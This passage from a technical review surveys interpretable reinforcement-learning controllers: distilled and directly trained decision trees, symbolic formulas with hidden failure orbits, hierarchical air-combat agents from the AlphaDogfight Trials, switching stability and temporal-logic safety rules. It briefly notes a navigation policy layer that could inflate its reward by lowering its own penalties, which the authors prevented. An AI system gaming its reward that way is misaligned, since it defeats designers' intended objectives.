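
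### Training the tree itself

VIPER and program search both start from a network and convert it imperfectly into a tree or program. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoid this conversion by training a tree directly with reinforcement learning. They call it an interpretable continuous control tree (ICCT).

Ordinary trees are hard to train this way. Gradient methods rely on small changes in a coefficient producing small changes in the output, but moving a threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 has no effect unless an input falls between the two. Researchers had therefore used soft nodes:

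y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

The vector x holds the inputs, w their weights, b the threshold, and α the steepness. Each node in a soft tree sends a share y of the decision down one branch and 1 − y down the other, so every leaf contributes to every action and no action can be traced along a single path. Earlier methods trained the soft tree and then replaced its nodes with hard splits, which could make it perform much worse. In Paleja and colleagues' lane-keeping test, this conversion lowered one tree's average score from 465 to −43,526.

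An ICCT makes the splits hard throughout training:

1. Each node keeps only its largest weight, so it tests a single input.
2. The node sends the whole decision down one branch, depending on whether α(wx − b) is positive.
3. When training adjusts the coefficients, it uses the gradient of the soft version.

Suppose a node has inputs 2 and 3, weights 2 and 1, a threshold of 1 and a steepness of 1. It drops the second input and computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The soft value would be 0.95, but the node rounds it to 1 and takes the first branch. Its test is equivalent to "is the first input greater than 0.5?" To keep the gradient, the software computes

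h = h_hard + h_soft − constant(h_soft)

where constant(·) has the same value as its argument but a derivative of zero. The last two terms cancel, so h equals the hard decision, but its derivative is that of the soft one. The gradient is only approximate, since it belongs to a slightly different function. The advantage is that the tree in training is the same tree that later controls the vehicle.

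Each leaf holds a short linear formula instead of a fixed action. One path in a tree for landing a simulated spacecraft applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the craft is rotating in the positive direction. Its formulas set the main engine to 2.1 times the tilt angle plus 0.2, and the side engines to 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5. A control engineer could regard this as gain scheduling with boundaries chosen in training. Unlike a gain table, the tree does not interpolate, so the command can jump at a boundary, and a noisy sensor could make it jump back and forth.

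These are average scores on three of the six test tasks, where higher is better:

| Policy | Spacecraft landing | Lane keeping | Multi-lane traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT, one input per leaf formula | 190 | 438 | 1,270 |
| ICCT, two inputs | 258 | 459 | 1,280 |
| ICCT, all inputs | 301 | 477 | 1,249 |
| Better of two smaller networks | 289 | 475 | 1,240 |
| Largest network | 299 | 478 | 1,012 |

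Paleja and colleagues report that their trees perform up to 33% better than the baselines in driving scenarios, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. The 33% is for the multi-lane task and compares the tree with the average of three networks, one of which did very badly. The tree's advantage over the best of the three is about 3%. The parameter figure compares the trees with the largest network, which had 83,458 parameters. The two-input tree still did well to match the best-performing network, which had 3,266 parameters, about 16 times as many as the tree.

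They also tested trees on a simulated stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan. Over ten runs, a tree with four leaves and two inputs per formula had no unsafe lane changes, collisions or hard braking. With one input per formula, a four-leaf tree scored only 6% less but made 30 unsafe lane changes, so the score barely reflected the difference in safety. In a demonstration with 14 small robot cars on a figure-8 track, a tree controlled one car while a screen highlighted the active branch. This showed that the method runs on real hardware, but it did not compare the tree with other controllers.

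An engineer can also quickly check what a tree can command. Each leaf applies to a box-shaped region of the inputs, and a linear formula always has its largest and smallest values at the corners of a box. Verifying a rule such as "never accelerate hard with a person within 5 metres" therefore takes time proportional to the number of nodes. This check does not cover how the car responds to the commands.

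### Formulas that match the network and still fail

The most compact policy is a single formula. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, studied formulas for swinging a pendulum up and balancing it, using a motor too weak to lift it directly. One that Landajuela and colleagues had published earlier sets the motor's torque to

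a = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω) / cos θ + 0.27

where θ is the angle from upright and ω is the rate of rotation. Near upright, sin θ is close to θ and cos θ is close to 1, so the formula becomes roughly −20.5θ − 3.1ω + 0.27. The torque pushes the pendulum back towards upright and damps its motion. Near the bottom cos θ is close to −1, which reverses the sign of the ω term, so the torque pushes in the direction of motion and builds up the swing. A reader can work out the whole strategy from one line.

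In the simulator used for training, the formula scored an average of −150 over 100 runs, and a deep network scored −149. Cyranka and colleagues then changed how the simulator calculates motion, keeping the physics and the time step the same. The original method updates the speed first and computes the angle from the new speed, while the alternative uses the old speed. With the alternative, the network scored −138, but the formula dropped to −703 because the pendulum kept oscillating from some starting positions.

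To find such cases systematically, they ran an evolutionary search for starting states that led to the largest penalties. They refined promising trajectories into exactly repeating orbits, then used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges certain to contain the true values, to prove that the orbits exist. They proved that the published formula has bad orbits under the alternative calculation at the original time step, and under both calculations at steps as small as 0.001 seconds. Smaller steps follow the motion of a real pendulum more closely, so crude simulation alone does not explain the orbits.

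The team also produced its own formulas by training a network, running an evolutionary search for short formulas that fitted the network's recorded actions, and tuning the coefficients to increase the reward. The tuning was essential, since an untuned formula averaged −1,061, while the tuned ones averaged −207 and −165. One tuned formula provably has a bad orbit even in the simulator used to tune it.

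The worst trajectory found for this type of formula in that simulator scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps. This is 1,000 times −π², the score for a pendulum that hangs straight down without moving. This can happen because every term in the formulas contains sin θ or ω, and both are zero when the pendulum hangs at rest, so the motor applies no torque. A small push may be enough to free it, but a careful reader of the formulas could have predicted the problem, which was not visible in the average score. The orbits in which the pendulum keeps moving are much harder to predict from reading a formula, because they depend on how the formula and the pendulum interact over many steps.

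On the pendulum, the search found no lasting orbits for the deep network, though some of its trajectories were far worse than average. Cyranka and colleagues conclude that controllers with more parameters are more robust. The results on their second task, swinging up a pole on a cart, support this less clearly. The formula and a network with 25 neurons both had lower average scores than the deep network, but the small network had the worst single trajectory. The deep network also had some very poor trajectories when the time step was halved.

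These results seem to contradict the racing experiments, in which simple programs were more robust than a network. However, the two studies tested different disturbances and produced their policies differently. Engineers chose the structure of the racing programs because it is known to behave well, while the evolutionary search accepted any formula that fitted the network's actions. Robustness may therefore depend more on where a policy's structure comes from than on how short the policy is.

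The pendulum results also weaken the Rashomon argument for control. The published formula and the deep network had nearly the same average return, but only one of them was safe to move to a slightly different simulator. There may well be many policies with nearly the best average return, including some readable ones, but they may not be equally safe to transfer.

### Large trees and measures of readability

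Rudin notes that people can handle only about seven items at once. The tree that Bastani and colleagues distilled for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, close to the network's 4,189. If a tree of that size is balanced, a patient person could simulate it one state at a time, using about 13 comparisons to work out each action. Reviewing the whole policy would mean checking nearly 4,900 leaves, which a certifier could not realistically do.

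Testing readability on people is expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose two measurements that a computer can make. The time taken to compute one action is a proxy for the effort of working it out by hand, and the policy's size in bytes is a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. For a fair comparison, they first rewrite every policy as a plain list of Python steps. For example, a linear policy for driving a car up a hill becomes three formulas, one per action, such as 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575, and the car takes the action with the highest score.

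In one study, researchers distilled networks into about 40,000 policies of four types: linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees whose nodes test combinations of inputs, and small neural networks. Trees were more interpretable than networks when interpretability was measured by computing time, but when it was measured by size, a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type offered the best balance of readability and reward on every task. A small network was best for landing a spacecraft, and a tree was best for Pong. The number of inputs was the strongest predictor of how readable a good policy could be. Some fairly simple policies solved tasks with 17 or 20 inputs, but none of the distilled policies solved the submarine game Seaquest, which had 180.

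The researchers offer indirect evidence for their two measurements by showing that the results agree with earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than equations. A processor multiplies by 30.830 about as easily as it compares two numbers, but people find the multiplication harder. The measurements also ignore what variable names mean, so renaming "airspeed" as "x7" would hardly change either of them.

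Large trees can also be pruned. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start from distilled trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Their best method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones, and runs the policy again. It keeps a cut only if the average reward stays above a set floor, and it records every accepted cut so that a reviewer can follow the process. On a version of the spacecraft task, the full tree scored 237 and a tree with 32 leaves scored 206, just above the success threshold of 200, but a tree with 116 leaves scored only 138. Scores varied widely between runs, so small differences mean little.

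Pruning a tree by how often its nodes are visited can be risky in safety-critical control. A branch that handles an engine failure may never be used in the test runs, so removing it would not lower the measured reward. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they check the reward, but this helps only if the test runs include the emergency. VIPER instead gives extra weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward, though it can only weight states that appear in its data. Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people found the smaller trees easier to understand.

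### Readable inputs

All these policies use inputs that a person can understand. A tree that tested the brightness of individual pixels would be explicit but useless to a reader. The Pong tree was trained to imitate a network that used screen images, but the tree itself received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. Verma and colleagues limited their experiments to symbolic inputs and left images for later work.

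This limitation is minor for an inner-loop flight controller, because its sensors measure named physical quantities. A car or an interceptor drone usually needs another network to turn camera images into positions first. To show why interpretability matters, Rudin and colleagues give the example of a car that crashes because its vision system fails, but a readable policy that acts on the vision system's output would not explain that failure.

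For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head of a particular species of bird, and bases its decision on the similarities. Such networks have classified images about as accurately as ordinary networks. None of the trees, programs or formulas described here includes a network of this kind.

### What readability costs in performance

On small tasks, readable policies often perform as well as neural networks. A tree with three nodes balances the cart-pole perfectly, and a four-leaf tree drove on the simulated highway as well as any of the networks. Simplifying a policy can even improve its performance. One of Ringer and Tokic's distilled trees landed the spacecraft with a score of 233, while the network it imitated scored 149, possibly because the network had overfitted.

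On harder tasks, trees perform clearly worse than neural networks. Ringer and Tokic's 1,024-leaf trees reached 56% of their network's score on a simulated running robot and 46% on a walking one, and Ringer and Tokic suggest that the limit on leaves caused the gap. Kohler and colleagues count the running robot among the tasks that fairly interpretable policies can solve, but their threshold for solving it is a score of 3,000, about a third of the 8,898 that Ringer and Tokic's network scored.

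Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A milder version of the rule would require developers to report how well readable alternatives performed. In control, either rule would need a better measure of performance than the average score. The pendulum formula matches the deep network on average score, and the 31-node Pong tree had a perfect average score even before the solver found a starting position from which it could lose.

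## Splitting a policy into manoeuvres and the controllers that fly them

A tree that copies a whole controller can need thousands of leaves, because it must account for every small movement. Engineers can make the readable part much smaller by splitting the policy in two. A high-level policy chooses a manoeuvre, such as a climbing turn, and lower-level controllers fly it. The lower level may stay opaque, on the assumption that an operator only needs to know which manoeuvre is in progress. When reinforcement learning trains at least one of the layers, researchers call this hierarchical reinforcement learning. The split resembles the one between outer and inner control loops, except that the upper layer picks from a list instead of adjusting a continuous command such as pitch rate.

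### Options and how a policy learns to choose them

The standard building block is the option. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define it by three parts:

o = ⟨I, π, β⟩

The start condition I marks the states in which the option may begin. The sub-policy π picks the actions while the option runs. The stopping condition β gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches. For example, an option for climbing to 5,000 feet might start only below 4,800 feet and above 200 knots. Its sub-policy would set the elevator and throttle 50 times a second. Its stopping probability would be 1 within 50 feet of the target height or below 180 knots, and 0 otherwise.

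Researchers often simplify these parts, for example by letting every option start anywhere and end either after a fixed number of steps or with the same small probability at each step. These choices affect how predictable the vehicle is. Suppose an option has a 2% chance of ending at each step, with 50 steps a second. It lasts one second on average, but 18% of the time it ends within a fifth of a second, and 13% of the time it runs for more than two seconds. An operator who saw the option's name would not know how long it would apply.

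The high-level policy, or chooser, selects among the options. In the simplest arrangement it selects one, waits until that option ends, and selects again, so its training can treat a whole option as a single action. If the option runs for τ steps, the reward for choosing it, R, is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way. Training then moves the estimated value of the option towards this reward plus the discounted value of the best option in s′, the state where the first one ended:

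Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + η [R + γ^τ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here η sets the size of the correction. Suppose an option yields a reward of 1 at each of three steps, γ is 0.9, and the best next option has a value of 10. Then R is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and the discounted value of the next option is 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, for a total of 10. If the old estimate was 8 and η is 0.1, the new estimate is 8 + 0.1 × (10 − 8) = 8.2.

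Five minutes of flight at 50 steps a second contains 15,000 actions, but only 60 choices if each option lasts five seconds. With fewer choices, it is easier to learn which one led to a late reward. However, Klissarov and colleagues point out that a fixed set of options may exclude the best behaviour. If the only turns on the list are at 3 g and 5 g, the chooser cannot select a 4 g turn, even when that would work best.

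Engineers can write the sub-policies by hand, train each one separately with its own reward, or let them emerge during training. The choice strongly affects whether a person can make sense of the sub-policies.

### What an operator would have to follow

A policy that sets aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second produces 200 numbers a second. If a chooser instead picks one of eight named manoeuvres each second, the operator has only one word a second to follow. A safety pilot can also object more easily to "dive" at low altitude than to an elevator deflection of −2.4 degrees. Klissarov and colleagues similarly argue that people can follow and correct a walking robot more easily through a skill such as "reach the stairs" than through the forces at its joints. They add that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour.

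A manoeuvre's name still leaves out much of what determines the vehicle's path. At 200 metres per second, a level turn has a radius of about 1,440 metres at 3 g and 690 metres at 6 g. An operator who reads "left turn" knows which way the aircraft will go, but may misjudge its position ten seconds later by more than a kilometre.

### Hierarchy in the AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known flight hierarchy competed in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a series of simulated one-on-one fights between F-16s. Eight teams entered agents, which fought each other in the final in August 2020 (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). An agent did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone extending from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of its own nose. It lost if it ran out of health or sank below 1,000 feet.

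Lockheed Martin's agent came second. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, gave it three sub-policies, each trained with a different reward:

- "Control zone" earned reward for getting behind the opponent, where the opponent could do little about it.
- "Aggressive shooter" earned reward for pointing at the opponent from any direction, with hits at 1,000 feet worth about twice as much as hits at 2,900.
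- "Conservative shooter" had the same aim, but hits had the same weight at every distance.

The team trained the three sub-policies, froze them, and then trained the chooser. Any sub-policy could start at any time, and the chooser selected again after every fifth action. That is ten choices a second, or up to 3,000 in a five-minute fight, which is too many for anyone to follow live.

The combined policy fought better than its individual sub-policies. In 100 test fights against the conservative shooter alone, the version that went to the final won 62 and lost 26. Against the aggressive shooter alone, it won 65 and lost 16. The chooser had trained against individual sub-policies, which may partly explain these results. The combined policy also beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator.

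The winner, an agent from the small company Heron Systems, beat the pilot by the same score. Host reports in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* that Brett Darcey, the company's vice president of research, attributed the victory to learning everything by reinforcement, from aircraft control to tactics. He contrasted this with rivals who used expert systems or a "hybrid-hierarchical model". His description suggests that the agent was a single flat network with no separate chooser, but it does not establish this, since engineers can also train several networks together from end to end.

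Even if Heron's agent was flat, it differed from Lockheed Martin's in too many other ways for the result to show how much hierarchy reduces performance. In Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the final, Heron's lead developer Benjamin Bell credited the win to smoother control. Heron's agent issued about 10 commands a second, while many rivals seemed to issue 50. When the two agents flew nose to nose, each doing damage, Heron's won many of the exchanges because it held its aim more steadily. It had also trained against a league of 102 different agents. These advantages have little to do with whether a policy chooses among named manoeuvres. As far as anyone has described its design, Heron's agent had no such menu, so the result does show that an agent can win without one. The contest measured damage and wins, not how well a pilot could predict either agent.

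### Hand-built manoeuvres, commanders and the Gripen E

A simulated dogfighter from 2024 is closer to what an operator would want. Its designers built a control law for the four channels and a library of eight basic fighter manoeuvres on top of it. They used reinforcement learning only to train the network that chooses between manoeuvres. This network estimates the value of each manoeuvre in the current state and picks the one with the highest value. The dogfighter won 85.75% of its fights against an opponent controlled by a decision tree, the kind it had trained against, and also did well against unfamiliar opponents.

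The designers recognised some of the agent's tactics, such as yo-yos, in which a fighter climbs or dives during a turn to trade speed for height, or height for speed, and so adjusts how fast it turns. The agent also developed a tactic they call "Dive and Chase", which exploited a weakness in the opponent. Because the chooser could only combine manoeuvres from the library, people could describe the new tactic in familiar terms once they had seen it, but they could not have predicted it from the library.

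Some of the practice opponents that DeMay and colleagues built for the AlphaDogfight teams were readable at both levels. A small hand-written program recognised the state of the fight and picked a strategy, and conventional controllers carried it out. If an enemy closed in from behind, for example, the program could pick "flare", which slowed the aircraft sharply so that the enemy overshot. But the most capable opponents that DeMay and colleagues built were learned.

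The case for a hierarchy is stronger with several aircraft, because each one adds more commands. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) trains a commander policy that tells each aircraft to fight or escape, in a two-dimensional simulation at constant altitude. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) moves to three dimensions and a detailed flight model. Its commander chooses between "engage", "attack" and "defend" for each aircraft in a team of F-16s and A-4 Skyhawks. All aircraft of one type share the same sub-policies and commander, so six sub-policies and two commanders are enough for any number of aircraft. In a three-against-three fight, a supervisor would have to follow three orders instead of fifteen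 controls (five per aircraft, including the trigger).

Saab has tested a different kind of hierarchy on a real fighter. *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (Aviation International News, 2026) reports that the company has tested its own agents aboard a Gripen E for about two years, on tasks that include assessing an area and judging battle damage. *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that an agent controlled the aircraft autonomously in trials of combat beyond visual range. Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, said in October that the agents were ready for operational use and that the only obstacle was the customer's ability to absorb them.

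The Gripen E's architecture separates mission software from flight-critical functions, so engineers can change an agent without changing the software that keeps the aircraft flying. This lets Saab field new agents faster, and it limits the damage a faulty agent can do and how much a certifier has to review again. The separation does not make the agent's choices easier to understand.

### What a manoeuvre's name leaves out

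Researchers have mostly asserted, rather than tested, that hierarchy helps people understand a policy. The 2024 dogfighter's designers write that their framework significantly improves interpretability, and point to the manoeuvres they recognised. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues list explainability among their contributions because people can analyse the layers separately. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues write that the structure supports "structured and explainable reasoning". Pope and colleagues had a former pilot and an Air Force officer watch a few recorded fights, and adjusted the rewards until the behaviour looked right. This helped shape the sub-policies, but the team did not test whether an observer could tell which one was active or what it would do next. A proper test would involve showing some pilots the active sub-policy's label, hiding it from others, and asking both groups where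 the aircraft will be in five seconds.

One reason to want that test is that a sub-policy's label may not fit its behaviour, since engineers usually name it after the reward they used to train it. Lockheed Martin's conservative shooter is an example. Its penalty for coming under fire was the same at all distances, so Pope and colleagues describe it as a relatively aggressive evader. The aggressive shooter was penalised less for fire from far away and evaded less aggressively. An operator who took "conservative" to mean gentle flying would have been wrong whenever the aircraft was under attack.

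Each of the three sub-policies could fight a whole engagement by itself, so they were closer to fighting styles than to manoeuvres in the ordinary sense. "Control zone" describes the position the aircraft is trying to reach, but not whether it will turn left, climb or slow down to get there.

The commander's orders in the three-dimensional simulation are similarly ambiguous. The "defend" sub-policy earns its main reward by increasing the distance to the enemy:

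reward = (new distance − old distance) / size of the map

The order "defend" means running away, though a supervisor might reasonably expect an aircraft with that order to protect its teammates. Each sub-policy also observes only the nearest enemy, so an aircraft with the order "attack" could switch targets when another enemy came closer, with no change in the label.

Options discovered in training may have no human meaning. Some methods give each option a number and reward the agent if a second network can predict the number from the behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues note that this only requires the behaviours to be distinguishable. For example, option 3 might bank left above 300 knots and right below that speed, which the second network could easily learn to recognise. An operator who read "option 3" would learn little, and any name an engineer gave it later would be a post-hoc explanation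 that somebody would have to check.

Even with perfect labels, the chooser is usually still a neural network. Lockheed Martin's had 7,168 hidden neurons. Its output shows which sub-policy is active, but not why, or what change in the situation would lead to a different choice. If its values for three manoeuvres are 50.2, 50.1 and 31, a tiny change in the readings could swap the first two. Displaying all the values, rather than only the name of the winner, would at least reveal the near tie.

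Pope and colleagues found that identical networks gave outputs that differed by about a millionth when run on different graphics processors. These differences compounded 50 times a second and were sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The team had to cut the networks' inputs to six decimal places and their actions to two before the agent behaved consistently on both kinds of processor.

Distillation may work better for the opaque chooser than for an opaque flight controller. VIPER needs a list of actions and an estimated value for each, so it suits a chooser with eight possible outputs. The resulting tree would not have to reproduce continuous elevator movements, and its tests could use quantities pilots already discuss, such as range, closing speed and height. It would still have to be small enough to read, and accurate in states the original chooser seldom visited.

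### Switching between stable controllers

A hierarchy can also behave worse than any of its parts. Suppose a vehicle has two errors, x and y, in units that make them comparable. Controller A changes them at each step as follows:

x(next) = 0.5x + 2y

y(next) = 0.5y

Controller B is its mirror image:

x(next) = 0.5x

y(next) = 2x + 0.5y

In matrix form, A is [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and B is [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]. Both are stable. If A runs alone from x = 0 and y = 1, y halves at each step, while x rises to 2, stays there for one more step and then decays, reaching 0.125 after eight steps. B does the same with the two errors swapped.

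If the chooser alternates between them, the errors grow. Starting again from (0, 1), A gives (2, 0.5) and B turns this into (1, 4.25). Two more steps give (4.5, 19.1), and another two give (20.2, 85.5). A converts the error in y into a larger one in x before its damping takes effect, and B then converts it back into a still larger one in y. To calculate the long-run growth, multiply the matrices:

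BA = [[0.25, 1], [1, 4.25]]

The larger eigenvalue of this product is about 4.49, so some states grow by that factor every two steps. An engineer could read both controllers, prove that each is stable, and name each accurately, and the vehicle could still go out of control.

One remedy is a minimum dwell time, which forces the chooser to keep each controller for a certain number of steps. For this pair, the effect is easy to calculate:

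| Steps with each controller before switching | Growth of the worst-affected state over one full cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.39 |

Four steps are too few. After any run of five or more steps, the combined error, √(x² + y²), is at most 63% of its value at the start of the run, so no order of switching can make it grow in the long run. A dwell time also helps the operator, because a new label is certain to stay for a while.

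Requiring the chooser to keep each manoeuvre for at least five steps slows its reactions. At ten steps a second, five steps take half a second, in which an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second covers 100 metres. If another aircraft appears during that time, the chooser must either wait or switch early, and the guarantee no longer holds if it switches early often. Neither Lockheed Martin's agent nor the three-dimensional commander has a minimum. The commander's options last at most 15 low-level steps, which prevents an order from becoming outdated but does not prevent rapid switching.

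Engineers can avoid the dwell time if they find a common Lyapunov function, which is a single measure of error that every controller reduces at every step. Switching between the controllers in any order is then harmless. No such function exists for A and B, since alternating between them makes the errors grow. For hand-built linear controllers, engineers can search for one with standard software and adjust the controllers if the search fails. This is much harder when the sub-policies are networks with thousands of neurons.

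### Guarantees for chains of manoeuvres

Switching can destroy properties other than stability. Lockheed Martin's sub-policies had each learned to stay above the 1,000-foot floor, but Pope and colleagues still had to penalise the chooser for flying low, because it could otherwise learn combinations that took the aircraft too close to the floor. Even with the penalty, one early version lost seven of 300 test fights by breaching the floor, while the version in the final lost none that way. Hierarchy was not the only cause of such losses in the trials. Bell said Heron's agents had at one stage hit the floor almost half the time in defensive situations.

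A penalty makes low flying less attractive, but it does not rule it out. The three parts of an option allow something stronger. Suppose engineers prove two facts about every manoeuvre, for all states that meet its start condition:

1. The aircraft stays above the floor until the manoeuvre ends.
2. The manoeuvre ends in a state where at least one other manoeuvre may start.

If the first manoeuvre starts correctly, the aircraft is safe until that manoeuvre ends, and another can then start correctly. The same holds for every later manoeuvre, so the aircraft stays above the floor whatever the chooser selects, provided the software blocks any manoeuvre whose start condition is not met. The engineers have to analyse only the eight manoeuvres, not the more than a billion possible sequences of ten, and they do not have to understand the chooser.

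The argument fails if the chooser can interrupt a manoeuvre. Suppose a dive may start above 4,000 feet and always levels off at 1,500, while a hard turn loses up to 1,200 feet and may start only above 2,500. Each is safe if completed. But if the chooser breaks off the dive at 1,800 feet and begins the turn, the aircraft could sink to 600. The software must either forbid the interruption or check the turn's start condition at that moment. Lockheed Martin's design had no start conditions and chose again every tenth of a second, so engineers had no natural place to add this check.

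Sometimes engineers can show only that a failure is unlikely. If each manoeuvre has at most a 0.1% chance of failing from any permitted start, the chance of at least one failure in 20 manoeuvres is at most 2%. For the 3,000 choices that Lockheed Martin's chooser could make in one fight, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 300%, which is uninformative. Longer manoeuvres are therefore easier to reason about as well as easier to follow, if engineers can still prove the 0.1% limit for each one.

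The proofs also have to cover the whole start condition, not just the states that came up in training. Hand-built manoeuvres have a major advantage here, because engineers can analyse their control laws with the methods they already use for gain schedules. Their names are also more trustworthy, because someone wrote each manoeuvre to do what its name describes. Pope and colleagues object that choosing from a list of discrete behaviours limits what an agent can express and may make it less effective. The 85.75% win rate shows that such an agent can still fight well, but not whether the restriction makes it less effective, because Lockheed Martin's agent and the 2024 dogfighter never met the same opponents.

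### Named variables inside the network

A policy can also pass a meaningful quantity between its layers instead of choosing from a list. Qin and Zhao (2026), in *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, applied this approach to a small ground robot that drives to a target around obstacles. A network compresses laser scanner readings, and a further layer turns the result into two numbers, one for safety and one for efficiency. The rest of the policy sets the robot's speed and turning from these numbers and the compressed readings.

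During training, the two numbers also adjust the reward, for example by changing the penalties for turning or for coming close to an obstacle. The layer that sets the numbers could therefore increase its reward just by lowering the penalties. Qin and Zhao prevented this by training that layer only on the reward for the task itself, which is to reach the target quickly and directly without a collision.

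Qin and Zhao examined four moments of one simulated run to show that the numbers have the intended meaning. At the start, with the robot far from its target, safety was 0.46 and efficiency 0.54. As the robot turned near obstacles, the balance shifted towards safety and the penalty for turning fell by about half. Close to the target, with obstacles nearby, safety reached 0.76. A real robot showed similar changes as it moved through a cluttered area. These patterns match what a person would expect, but Qin and Zhao chose the examples and judged the match themselves, without asking anyone else to predict the robot's behaviour from the numbers.

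Another of their experiments shows how easily such a variable can go wrong. They trained one version of the robot to imitate a teacher throughout, and another to imitate it closely for only the first fifth of training. Both learned to drive along a narrow corridor with about the same success rate, but the first version's numbers stayed on the side of safety even though the corridor called for efficiency. Qin and Zhao attribute this to a bias copied from the teacher.

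The design also allows the policy to act without using the two numbers. The motion layers receive the compressed readings directly, so they could detect danger from those alone, and the safety number would then rise near obstacles without affecting the robot. Driving models whose written reasons hardly influence the trajectory have the same weakness. An experimenter could easily check for it here by keeping the robot's position and all other inputs fixed, raising the safety number from 0.2 to 0.8, and seeing whether the robot slows down or steers wider.

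## Logical rules and safety constraints on a learned policy

Hand-built manoeuvres with proven start and end conditions can keep an aircraft above a minimum altitude even if nobody understands the network that chooses between them. For policies without named manoeuvres, engineers can get similar guarantees by writing a rule in formal logic and building it into the controller. They can reward the policy for satisfying the rule during training, add a separate component that checks each action at run time and replaces those that break the rule, or build the policy so that it can output only permitted actions. In each case a person can read the rule, though usually not the network it applies to.

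### Writing a rule in signal temporal logic

"Stay above 500 feet" does not say for how long, or whether a brief dip matters. Signal temporal logic (STL) removes this ambiguity. Its formulas start from comparisons such as h ≥ 500, where h is the altitude in feet, and join them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, define three operators that add time:

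- G_[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now ("always").
- F_[a,b] φ means that φ holds at some moment in that interval ("eventually").
- φ U_[a,b] ψ means that ψ holds at some moment in that interval, and that φ holds until then.

The altitude rule for the next ten seconds is G_[0,10](h ≥ 500). Formulas can also contain other formulas. If c is the climb rate, then

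G_[0,60](h < 1000 → F_[0,5](c > 0))

means that whenever the aircraft is below 1,000 feet during the next minute, it must be climbing at some point in the following five seconds.

STL also has a robustness score, which measures by how much a flight satisfies or violates a formula. For h ≥ 500, the score is h − 500. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest score in the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. Altitudes of 620, 560, 510 and 530 feet have margins of 120, 60, 10 and 30, so the rule "always at least 500 feet" scores +10. If the third reading were 480, the score would be −20. A positive score means the flight satisfies the rule. With a score of +10, if the altimeter error is below 10 feet, the aircraft was above 500 feet at all four readings, though it could have dropped below 500 between them.

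The score is easy to compute, but it reflects only the worst moment of a flight, so a flight at a steady 510 feet also scores +10. Like saliency, the score depends on units when a formula combines different quantities. In the climbing rule, an aircraft at 900 feet whose best climb rate in the next five seconds is 8 feet per second scores +8 at that moment. An aircraft at 1,200 feet scores at least +200 even if it is descending, because the rule does not yet apply to it. Someone comparing the two scores might think the second aircraft was following the rule much better.

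### Rewarding a task written in logic

A designer can use the robustness score directly as a reward. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) instead uses linear temporal logic, an older relative of STL that deals with statements that are either true or false at each step, such as "the drone is at point A".

Suppose a drone must keep visiting points A and B and never enter a restricted zone. If every visit earned a reward, the drone might circle A forever. Hasanbeig and colleagues' method first turns the logical formula for these requirements into an automaton, a small diagram of stages with arrows between them. The automaton moves to a new stage when something relevant happens, such as the drone reaching A. At the start, reaching either point earns a reward. After reaching A, the drone earns nothing more until it reaches B, and then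 A counts again. Entering the zone leads to a stage from which no further reward is possible.

The policy receives the current stage along with the drone's position, because the right action at a given place depends on which point the drone visited last. An operator could also read the stage on a display, for example as "A done, B next", but this would not show which way the drone will fly to B.

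Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that, for a finite number of states and actions, the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. That probability may still be low. If strong winds cause even the best policy to fail three times in ten, perfect training cannot reduce the failure rate any further.

A reward cannot prevent violations while the policy is still learning. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore add a "safe padding", which they compare to a trainee helicopter pilot lifting off slightly and landing again before trying anything harder. The agent starts with a rough model of its own motion and can observe only nearby danger. It uses this knowledge to avoid actions it judges too risky, and it accepts a wider range of actions as it gathers experience.

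### Checking each action with a shield

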